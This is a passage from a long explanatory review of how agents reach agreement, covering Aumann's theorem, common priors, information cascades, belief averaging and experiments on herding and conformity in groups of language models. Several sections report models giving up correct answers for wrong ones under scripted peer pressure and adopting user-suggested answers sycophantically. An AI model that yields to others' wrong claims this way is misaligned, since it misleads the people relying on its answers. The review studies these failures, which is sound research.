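Each large disagreement therefore reduces the error. The error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements must eventually stop. In all but a fraction δ of cases, the two parties agree to within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds, which matches Aaronson's bound. Their final predictions are more accurate than their initial ones.

A developer can check conversation calibration from records, which is impossible for a common prior. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for converting any predictive model into one that is conversation-calibrated. With more than two agents, it is enough for one central agent to be conversation-calibrated with each of the others, and each of them with it. That would suit systems where a lead agent consults several subagents. But the guarantee covers a long series of questions with known outcomes, so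 it offers little help with a single unusual question. It also doesn't solve the coin problem, because two agents that always say 1/2 are perfectly conversation-calibrated.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, add a condition under which agreement does use both agents' evidence. They compare the agents with a set of prediction rules that can draw on everything both agents know. Whenever one of these rules beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only one agent's evidence must also beat a constant guess, if only slightly. If this condition holds and each agent keeps making the best use of its own evidence in light of what the other says, their final predictions are at least as accurate as the best rule in the set. The result holds for rules that take a weighted sum of the evidence, whatever the data look like. It doesn't help with the coins, since no weighted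 sum of the two coins predicts a match better than always saying 1/2.

Agents who stop communicating once they agree can make very poor decisions. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who have to choose an action together. Let c be the smallest number of bits they would have to exchange to choose perfectly. In some problems, the agents agree on an action immediately but earn a reward of at most 2^(−c/2), where the largest possible reward is 1. If c is 10, their reward is at most about 0.03.

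Agents can take extremely long to reach an agreement that further conversation would not change. In some problems, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of different observations an agent could have made. A million possible observations would then require roughly a million rounds, even though an agent could send its actual observation in 20 bits. Bedaywi and colleagues recommend designing the conversation for the problem instead of having agents announce their opinions until they converge. If a short conversation that leads to good decisions exists, their algorithm finds one that is nearly as good in a practical amount of time, but it needs to know the probability of every combination of observations.

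In practice, messages can also get lost or garbled, so that agents never quite reach common knowledge. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) prove in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* that agents who come close to common knowledge also come close to agreement. They extend this result to agents who keep exchanging posteriors over a noisy channel.

### Does rationality require a common prior?

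For a single question with no track record, Aumann's theorem still depends on a common prior. John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann noticed that his own theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He didn't consider this conclusive, since each may suspect the other of systematic bias.

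In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. He also objects that, by the theorem, people with common priors could never disagree publicly about anything, yet people who seem rational do so all the time.

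Lederman replied in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014) that this objection targets the wrong assumption. Aumann's proof requires agents to share a prior, update on it correctly, and have common knowledge of which prior they share and that they all update correctly. Lederman constructs examples in which agents share a prior, update correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, but still disagree because they lack common knowledge of the prior or of the correct updating. So a public disagreement between rational people doesn't prove that their priors differ.

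Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offers a positive argument for common priors by asking where priors come from. Suppose two astronomers have seen the same data, but one has a prior of 0.8 that the universe is infinite and the other has a prior of 0.3. Hanson imagines what the first astronomer would have believed before he had any prior, when he didn't yet know which priors nature would hand out. Let q stand for these earlier beliefs. Hanson's consistency condition is that learning which priors everyone received should lead the astronomer to the prior he actually has:

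q(infinite | mine is 0.8, hers is 0.3) = 0.8.

The condition would apply equally if nature had swapped the priors:

q(infinite | mine is 0.3, hers is 0.8) = 0.3.

The first astronomer must therefore believe that the universe is more likely to be infinite if he is the one who got the higher prior. That is hard to defend if priors come from genes or upbringing, since neither depends on the size of the universe. If he accepts that a swap was just as likely whatever the universe is like, the two probabilities on the left must be equal, so the two priors must be equal too. Hanson concludes that rational agents can have different priors only if they also disagree about how they came to have them.

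The weak point is the consistency condition, which concerns beliefs that nobody ever held, as Hanson acknowledges by calling them counterfactual. Someone who treats a prior as the starting point of all reasoning can refuse to justify it by something earlier. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the astronomers should have the same prior, not which one.

Theorists have also questioned how much the dispute over common priors matters. *Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman, 1995) shows that if agents' priors rule out the same states, assuming a common prior hardly matters for results that involve only finitely many levels of beliefs about others' beliefs. Common knowledge involves infinitely many levels, which is why the assumption has such strong consequences in Aumann's theorem. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) derives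 an agreement theorem without a common prior or partitions. It starts from a family of probabilities, each conditional on some body of information, and links them through the chain rule of probability.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a language model come closer to having a common prior than any two people do, because they have the same weights and so bring the same dispositions to every question. If they also read the same documents, then in Aumann's terms they are in the same cell, and they have the same posterior before any of them speaks, apart from the randomness in how they generate text. They would agree just as readily if the documents were wrong, so a listener who has already heard one copy learns almost nothing from hearing the others agree. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) makes a similar point about a single model that answers several times or evaluates its own answers. The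 model's outputs all come from closely related probability distributions, so their agreement may reflect only which answers are most probable under the model, not which are true.

Copies that read different documents can learn more from each other. They share a prior but hold private evidence, as in the theorem, so exchanging probabilities could in principle bring them to the answer that the documents, taken together, support. But that answer also depends on the shared prior, which may be badly wrong.

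Suppose a model gives a prior of 0.9 to a kind of claim that is true only half the time. Two copies of the model each receive an independent report that the same claim of this kind is false, and each report has a 70% chance of being right. After exchanging probabilities, the copies agree on odds of 9 × (3/7)², which is a probability of 0.62 that the claim is true. With the correct prior of 0.5, the probability would be 0.16. The copies can't discover the mistake by talking to each other, because each interprets every message with the same faulty prior. An agent with a different prior would at least disagree, and a developer could then investigate.

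Using a different model helps only if its prior is different, and models from different companies often make the same errors. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) reports strong agreement among leading language models that judged the quality of debates, but attributes part of it to similar training data among models of the same family.

All of this assumes that the models update on what they hear approximately as Bayes' rule requires. Agreement alone is no evidence that they do. As Aaronson points out, two agents who ignored their evidence and always answered 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. A developer with records of past conversations and outcomes can test this better by checking whether, given what each model had just heard, claims turned out true as often as its replies implied.

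## How can agents who learn from each other's choices all settle on a mistake?

Aumann's agents announce their probabilities and keep talking until nobody has a reason to revise. Agents often learn much less from each other. Each may answer once, in turn, knowing what earlier agents chose but not why or how sure they were. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational agents in this position soon ignore their own evidence and copy earlier agents, and that the whole group may copy a mistake. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research that followed, mentions patients who refuse good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue refused.

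### Why the third agent copies

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and agents take turns answering yes or no. Each agent wants its own answer to be right and has one piece of private evidence, called a signal. Each signal is right 70% of the time, and the signals are independent given the truth. Agents see the earlier answers but not the earlier signals, and an agent whose total evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

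The first agent has only its own signal, so its answer reveals that signal to everyone. The second agent's answer reveals its signal too. If its signal matches the first agent's, it gives the same answer, and if the two signals conflict, the evidence is balanced and it follows its own. The third agent is the first that may have a reason to ignore its own signal.

| Earlier answers | Own signal | Odds that the claim is true | Answer |
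|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 7:3 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 49:9 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 1:1 | No |
| Yes, yes | Yes | 343:27 | Yes |
| Yes, yes | No | 7:3 | Yes |

After two yeses, the third agent says yes whatever its signal is. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from that answer and copies for the same reason, as does everyone after it. If the first two answers differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first. So copying starts once one option leads by two answers.

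Two successive signals are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. They differ with probability 0.42, and then the next two agents start afresh. The chance that the group locks onto the wrong option is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09/0.58,

or about 16%. The number of agents doesn't appear in this formula. Copying will have started within the first ten agents 99% of the time, and after that a thousand more agents make no difference. If eleven agents answered independently and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

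Each agent still has a good reason to copy, because copying raises its chance of being right from 70% to about 84%. But later agents then never learn its private signal, so a run of identical answers provides only as much evidence as two independent reports, however long it gets. If the first two agents in a group of a hundred choose the wrong option and the other 98 copy them, about 69 of those copiers have private evidence for the right one.

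The outcome also depends on the order of the evidence. If the first four signals are yes, yes, no and no, everyone says yes, but if they are no, no, yes and yes, everyone says no.

The rule for balanced evidence also matters a lot. In the 1992 model, an agent with balanced evidence tosses a coin, so the second agent sometimes copies the first even though its own signal disagrees. The third agent can't tell when this has happened and copies them anyway. When each signal is right 70% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives a 25% chance that the agents settle on the wrong option.

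The group does worse if the first agent is slightly better informed than the rest. If the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the first agent's answer always outweighs the second agent's own signal. Everyone therefore copies the first agent, and the group is wrong 29% of the time. A developer who lets the strongest model answer first and shows its answer to the others risks the same result. The 2021 review notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, and that some courts still do, including those of the US Navy.

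### What breaks a cascade

Cascades depend on agents giving answers that don't show how sure they are. If agents reported exact probabilities, the third agent in the example would report 0.93 after a yes signal and 0.7 after a no signal, so the fourth agent could tell which signal the third had received. No evidence would be lost, and the group would eventually find the truth.

Agents that share their confidence may still learn nothing from each other if the confidence levels are too coarse. In an example from the 2021 review, agents want the best possible Brier score but can choose only 0, 0.5 or 1. If signals are right 70% of the time, an agent that follows its signal has an expected loss of 0.3, while an agent that says 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The first agent therefore says 0.5 whatever its signal, the second agent learns nothing from that answer, and everyone ends up saying 0.5. With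 five evenly spaced options, the first agent says 0.75 or 0.25, which reveals its signal, and the typical error of the group's eventual answer falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Weaker evidence needs a finer scale. If signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options do no better than three, because the nearest option to 0.51 is 0.5.

Strong private evidence can also break a cascade. Two yeses give odds of 49:9, or about 5.4:1, so an agent with evidence of 10:1 for no would say no, and later agents would notice. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) defines signals as bounded if there is a limit to how strong an agent's evidence can be. It proves that a group can settle on the wrong option forever only if signals are bounded. If they are unbounded, there is always a chance that a later agent will have stronger evidence than the crowd's, so mistakes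 eventually end.

These mistakes may still last a very long time, because agents with evidence strong enough to contradict the crowd become rarer as the crowd's apparent evidence grows. *Rational groupthink* considers agents who keep receiving new signals and watching each other's actions. The signals are normally distributed and therefore unbounded, but a group of any size still learns more slowly than four agents who can see each other's signals. Experiments also cannot establish that signals are unbounded, because they cannot distinguish strong evidence that is extremely rare from strong evidence that never occurs.

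Public evidence is easier for a designer to supply. Suppose a hundred agents have said yes, and then everyone sees a new report that points to no and is right 70% of the time. The hundred answers carry only as much evidence as two yes signals, and the report cancels one of them. The next agent with a no signal then has balanced evidence, so it follows its own signal and says no despite the hundred earlier answers.

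Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such reports help in the version with coin tosses. When private signals are right 75% of the time, the group is in the correct cascade by the thousandth agent with probability 0.81. An average of one public report per thousand agents raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. But a public report at the very start can do harm if it is only slightly more reliable than a private signal, because the first agent copies it and so does everyone else.

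### When agents keep averaging each other's beliefs

Agents in a team may instead share their probabilities over many rounds, adjusting them towards each other's each time. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. Each agent gives fixed weights to itself and to the agents it listens to, and in every round it replaces its belief with the weighted average of their beliefs and its own.

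Take three agents with these weights:

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every agent gives itself a weight of one half, but B and C both listen to A and not to each other. If A, B and C start at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their beliefs change as follows.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
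| 1 | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.7125 | 0.6375 |
| Eventually | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

They agree on 0.675, although the plain average of their starting beliefs is 0.6. The final belief is always a weighted average of the starting beliefs, and these final weights measure each agent's influence. An agent's influence is the sum of the weights that others (and the agent itself) give it, each multiplied by the influence of whoever gives it. For this group,

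a = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c,
b = 0.25a + 0.5b,
c = 0.25a + 0.5c.

The last two equations make b and c each half of a. Since the three must add up to 1, A has half the influence on the consensus and B and C have a quarter each, even if A's evidence is no better than theirs.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily reduce that share. If each of a thousand agents gives half its weight to itself and half to A, and A gives half its weight to itself and spreads the rest over them, A still has half the influence. In 2010, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson studied groups of this kind in which each agent starts with an unbiased estimate and an independent error. They showed that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the most influential agent's influence shrinks to zero.

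The error variance of the consensus is the variance of one agent's error multiplied by the sum of the squared influences. If one agent has half the influence, the consensus has at least a quarter of a single agent's error variance, so it can never be more accurate than the average of four independent agents. A lead agent that keeps sending its own summary to subagents may have this much influence, since every subagent hears from it and perhaps from nobody else.

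In the first round, averaging is correct if the errors are normal and independent and each agent weights the estimates it hears by their accuracy. But in the second round, half of what A hears from B came from A. Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel described this mistake in 2003 and called it persuasion bias, because people treat what they hear as new even when they have already taken it into account. An agent's influence then depends on its position in the network as well as on how much it knows.

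Double counting does more damage when agents multiply odds instead of averaging. Suppose one agent has a yes report that is right 70% of the time and another has no evidence. In each round, both multiply their odds by the other's. After the first round, both give yes the correct probability of 0.7. After the second they give it 0.84, and after the third 0.97, even though they still have only one report. A provenance record would let each agent leave out evidence it has already counted.

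Averaging fails differently from a cascade. In a cascade, an agent ignores its own evidence, and nobody else sees it. When agents average their beliefs, the evidence of every agent with some influence still affects the result, but some of it counts too much. Public evidence also has less effect on naive averaging than on a cascade, because each agent treats the others' old opinions as new reasons to move back toward them.

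### People trust their own evidence too much

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997, using small prizes and signals of known reliability. But people enter cascades less readily than the theory predicts. In 2010, Georg Weizsäcker combined the data from 13 such experiments and looked at cases where players would have earned more by following others against their own signal. In most of these cases, players followed their own signal instead. The average player contradicted their signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above about 2:1, although any odds above 1:1 would have justified doing so.

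This stubbornness makes the individual's choices less accurate but can help the group. Suppose signals are right 60% of the time and one option leads by two. If a player's own signal favors the other option, the odds are 3:2 that the signal is wrong, so copying would be right 60% of the time. A player who waits for odds of 2:1 before copying follows the signal instead and is right only 40% of the time. But if everyone behaves this way, and knows that the others do, copying starts at a lead of three instead of two, and the chance that the group settles on the wrong option falls from 31% to 23%. For the same reason, the 2021 review concludes that occasional overconfident agents can improve the decisions of everyone who comes later.

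### How strongly language models follow earlier choices

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, by Zhong and colleagues (2025), tested whether language models correctly weigh their own signals and other agents' choices. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, played a doctor, a lawyer and an investment analyst. The prompt gave the model one private signal and the decisions of one to three advisers, and stated how reliable each was. A weight of 1 on a signal or decision means the model moved its log odds by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

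| Task | Reliability of each signal | Weight on own signal | Weight on advisers | How often the model followed its own signal when evidence was balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty makes models give too much weight to the crowd. The evidence is weak, because each level of reliability appeared in only one kind of task, so the legal setting may have caused the difference. The effect is also smaller than it looks from the weights. One adviser who is right 55% of the time should move a model's belief from 0.5 to 0.55, and a weight of 1.55 moves it to about 0.58.

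The balanced cases may matter more for groups. In the cascade model, with signals that are right 70% of the time, agents who always follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced settle on the wrong option 16% of the time. If they followed their own signal in only 61% of balanced cases, as in the investment task, they would settle on the wrong option 23% of the time. The 23% is a projection, because the advisers' decisions were scripted and no model saw another model's answer.

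Other models have erred in the opposite direction. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), language models gave too much weight to private signals that contradicted their prior beliefs, so it took a stronger public belief to make them start copying than it would for Bayesian agents. People behave the same way in laboratory experiments. Whether a group of models falls into a cascade therefore depends on the models and the task, and a designer can't assume that they will copy more readily or less readily than the theory predicts.

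### Populations of language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let models respond to choices that other models had actually made. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts offered people 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik's team ran eight separate copies of this setup, called "worlds", and the same songs did well in some and badly in others.

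For the new version, Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 songs and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. In the independent world, agents saw no earlier choices. In eight "weak influence" worlds they saw how many recommendations each song had, and in eight "strong influence" worlds the most recommended songs also came first in the list. The researchers repeated this with 13 models, one at a time, for a total of 168,480 agents.

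Showing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. The average shift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about nine times the human shift under weak influence and four times under strong influence. For 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and all 13 under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal in the independent world did. In the human data, this happened only under strong influence.

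More capable models followed the crowd less. Under strong influence, GPT-5's recommendations shifted about as much as people's, while those of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, shifted more than eight times as much. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also varied slightly less from world to world than people did. All three now have stronger successors, so the averages over 13 models probably overstate the problem for today's most capable models.

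A model's early mistakes did not always fade, even when it was less susceptible to influence. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's popularity in the first and second halves of a run with its popularity in the independent world. Among people, the match was closer in the second half in 15 of 16 worlds, and in the strong-influence worlds the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Among the models, the correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change under strong influence was about zero. People seem to have kept enough of their own taste to correct the ranking, which fits their stubbornness in cascade experiments.

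The comparison with people is loose because the human participants heard real songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked. There was also no correct answer, since a song's "appeal" is just what the same model recommended when it saw no counts. An agent that has seen only 48 titles knows little about the songs, so it may be reasonable to start with the popular ones. When the agents could read twelve songs instead of four, the shifts were smaller, but the main patterns remained. Agents face the same bottleneck when they choose which documents to open from a list of search results, because a document that none of them opens can't affect their conclusions.

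Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked whether a developer could foresee a cascade by testing a single agent. They placed a thousand copies of one small model, Mistral 7B, in social networks and told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post. Each agent was instructed to maximise engagement and decided whether to share the post. Because the agents were sharing content rather than answering a question, these cascades can't be right or wrong.

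An agent's choice depended on more than the fraction of its contacts that had shared a post. It almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but if 20 of 100 had, it shared with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Small differences in wording and structure could decide the outcome for the whole network. In a sparse network, a post about gun rights spread from 1.6% of agents to 73%, while the reach of three other posts grew only gradually as the number of initial sharers increased.

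Predictions based only on the fraction were wrong for these cascades. When Baumann and Starnini instead measured how a single agent responded at each number of contacts, they could predict the full simulations well, including the point at which a post began to spread widely. Their agents were much easier to predict than agents that exchange arguments would be, because they had no memory and saw only the post and the counts.

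### Sharing everything can still produce a false winner

A group can also go wrong by never collecting the evidence it needs, unlike in a cascade, where the evidence exists but the group never sees it. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) set up a game in which ten managers repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates and saw whether each hire succeeded. In one condition, the managers learned only from their own hires. In the other, they saw a complete and accurate record of everyone's choices and results.

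When one group of candidates was better than the others, sharing results helped the managers find it and raised the total number of successful hires by 2.1% for simulated Bayesian agents, 4.75% for GPT-4o and 17% for people. But when all ten groups were equally good, sharing results led the managers to favour a few groups. GPT-4o agents that shared results made about 80% of their hires from a single group, while isolated agents hired 5% to 15% from each group. In over 78% of the games played by people, more than half of the final round's hires came from one group.

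The managers can all settle on the same mistake because they all see the same early results, which depend partly on luck. If the first few hires from one group do well, everyone favours that group and stops testing the others, so nobody finds out that the others are just as good. Isolated managers see different early results and end up favouring different groups. Because every group was equally productive, favouring one didn't reduce the Bayesian managers' success, but it did harm candidates from the other groups. In a later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, hiring professionals showed the same pattern.

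GPT-4o's groups were more unequal than the Bayesian ones, but the setups differed. The Bayesian agents played 1,000 rounds under a rule that kept them exploring, while the GPT-4o agents played 200 rounds and received summaries of the results. In further simulations, rules that encouraged more exploration, optimistic starting beliefs and a larger number of candidate groups all reduced the inequality, though none eliminated it.

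Making agents explore doesn't guarantee that they will benefit from each other. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language models chose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, either alone or with information from their peers. The social learners had no reliable advantage, partly because they sometimes failed to choose. Qwen agents completed a choice in 81% of rounds with peers, compared with 98% alone. When the researchers fixed this problem or forced the agents to explore independently, the social learners still didn't reliably outperform the solo ones. The agents also had to judge how much to trust their peers' discoveries compared with their own.

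### Conventions have no wrong answer

In some experiments on groups of language models, no choice can be a mistake, because the agents only need to make the same one. In one such experiment, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli found that populations of models develop shared conventions without anyone imposing them, and that a committed minority can switch the whole population to a different convention. If everyone agrees on a name for something, they have succeeded, so these results aren't evidence of false consensus.

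A group's choice can differ from what its members would choose alone. The research group NERDS (2026) describes a follow-up study in *PNAS*, in which randomly paired agents each picked a word and earned a reward if they matched. Agents remembered only their recent pairings and didn't know they belonged to a larger group. Some populations reliably settled on one of two words even though their members had no preference between them, and others settled on the word their members liked less. Larger populations were more predictable, but the size at which one word became practically certain to win ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A test with a few dozen agents may therefore not show which convention a much larger population will adopt.

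## Why do language models give up correct answers when others disagree?

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but people went along with the actors about a third of the time. Researchers now run a similar test on language models. A model answers a question, reads other agents' answers, and answers again. The researchers usually write the other agents' answers themselves, to control how many agents disagree and what they say.

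A harmful revision is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one. The rate of harmful revisions is not very informative without the rate of helpful ones, from wrong to correct, because a model that never changes its answer makes no harmful revisions but other agents can't correct it either. Models also change their answers when merely asked to think again, so measuring the effect of disagreement requires knowing how often they do this when no other agents are involved.

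### An answer with no speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, added another comparison, in which the prompt kept the wrong answer but didn't attribute it to anyone. They tested six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they found the wrong option to which the model gave the highest probability, inserted six lines asserting that option, and asked again. The models always gave their most probable answer, so any change came from the inserted text.

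| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting the wrong option, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| Six named people who sound fairly sure | 66.8% |
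| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Adding numbered people to the bare assertion lowered the rate by 9 percentage points, and adding the panel of professors raised it by 13. A test that used only the panel would have found 79.4% "conformity", but most of those changes also happen when the assertion isn't attributed to anyone.

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for following a group: people may treat the group's answers as evidence, or they may go along to fit in. Asch's experiment is famous because people seemed to go along to fit in. When a model changes its answer after reading a claim with no speaker, fitting in can't explain the change. The model may be treating the claim as evidence, or may simply be sensitive to what the prompt contains. The difference between 79.4 and 66.5 can't simply be attributed to social pressure, since a model might respond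 to a panel and to a bare assertion for different reasons. But without the no-speaker comparison, calling the behavior "conformity" assumes an explanation that nobody has tested, while "harmful revision" only describes what happened.

The result doesn't depend on exact wording, because six differently phrased assertions had almost the same effect (65.9%). Repetition isn't the cause either, because in a smaller test with two of the models, a single bare line overturned more correct answers (91.6%) than six identical lines did (74.7%). With named speakers, one overturned 51.3% and six overturned 62.7%.

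Some of the effect may be confusion. When all six lines gave the correct answer, the models still abandoned it 25.7% of the time, more than twice as often as after a request to double-check. When Hu and Qu had two models answer without seeing the answer options, the rate of harmful revision was 75.4% after the bare assertion, but it was already about 49% after a plain re-ask. These are small models that got fewer than half the questions right at first, and some of their correct answers must have been guesses.

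### Larger and newer models

Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Among Hu and Qu's three Qwen models, harmful revision after a bare assertion rose with size, from 62% to 73% to 92%. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When four scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models replaced 22.8% of their correct answers with it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They replaced 54.8% on GPQA, which has hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without offering options.

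On MMLU, the models gave up between 1.8% and 83.7% of their correct answers. Model size didn't predict this rate, but more accurate models tended to yield less often (correlation −0.64). Models also tended to yield less on subjects where their average accuracy was higher (correlation −0.92 across MMLU's 57 subjects). Hussain and Nielbo had no comparison in which models were asked again without seeing their peers' answers. However, on each test, at least 84% of the abandoned answers changed to the one the peers gave, which random instability wouldn't produce.

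Frontier models of 2026 also change their answers, though some do so far more often than others. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four of them by suggesting answers that contradicted the model's own. Half the suggestions were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% of the time when it came from a source such as an expert, a textbook or a software tool. Claude Opus 5 did so only 21% and 27% of the time, so it accepted fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 5 but also fewer correct ones.

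Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six even newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it tended to choose. It then chose between options after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it had written less often. Ten participants raised that word's share of the model's choices by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes written it on its own. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its most frequent choice, and zero for a word with a very different meaning.

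Several words can fit a blank, so these changes aren't mistakes, but they suggest that frontier models facing a crowd mainly switch between answers they already find plausible. Hu and Qu's small models were less selective. A randomly chosen wrong option overturned 60.7% of their correct answers, nearly as many as the most plausible wrong option did. Neither study of frontier models tested an answer that wasn't attributed to a speaker, so it is unknown whether these models, too, would mostly change their answers without that attribution.

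### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how often four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters changed correct answers to wrong ones (harmful revision) and wrong answers to correct ones (helpful revision). Six scripted peers either disagreed among themselves, all gave the correct answer, or all gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous correct peers raised helpful revision only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

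This comparison is uneven because the baseline already favored the correct answer. When the peers disagreed, three of them gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Qu and colleagues add that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that might have helped with them. The models behind the averages also behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed the group, giving up 95.5% of its correct answers to wrong peers and accepting 98.2% of corrections. Gemma 2 9B gave up 18.4% of its correct answers and accepted 5.0% of corrections.

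The larger models Hussain and Nielbo tested were easier to correct than to mislead. On MMLU, unanimous correct peers fixed about 60% of wrong answers, and unanimous wrong peers overturned about 25% of correct ones. The title of Qu and colleagues' paper therefore doesn't always hold. Whether a model is easier to mislead or to correct seems to depend on the model, the questions and the baseline.

Wrong peers can also create false consensus without making any agent less accurate. Among answers that were wrong from the start, 56.8% changed to the wrong answer that all six peers gave. Agents whose different mistakes might have cancelled out in a vote would then all make the same mistake.

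### Instability, yielding and persuasion

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used answers that models had really given. Five copies of GPT-4o, an older model, answered 4,900 questions, and the researchers kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed, which gave them 5,200 answers. They ran three separate follow-ups from each answer, asking the model to reconsider under different conditions: without seeing its peers' responses, after seeing their answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

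| What happened | Answers | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without seeing peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable alone, but switched to a peer's answer on seeing it | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Switched to a peer's answer only on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |

More than a third of the answers changed with no peers. Without this control, researchers would have attributed many of those changes to the peers. The rate depends heavily on the model. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

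Even the 960 probably overstates how often the model yielded to its peers. In total, 1,094 answers changed when the model saw its peers' answers but not when it reconsidered alone, while 581 changed only when it reconsidered alone. Some of the 581 may have stayed the same in the peer run because a peer agreed with them. But if many of the 581 were due to chance, many of the 1,094 were too. Overall, seeing the peers' answers raised the share of answers that changed by only 10 percentage points, from 37% to 47%.

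The 487 changes that required reasoning, which look like persuasion, made answers wrong slightly more often than right. Hao and colleagues also tested deliberately bad arguments on 500 cases selected because GPT-4o seemed susceptible. GPT-4o adopted a single peer's bare wrong answer 64% of the time, and 87% of the time when the peer added a plausible but wrong argument. Adding the argument raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. With text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing, the rate was 78% for GPT-4o and only 12% for DeepSeek, below its 20% for the bare answer.

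### Models trust their own kind more

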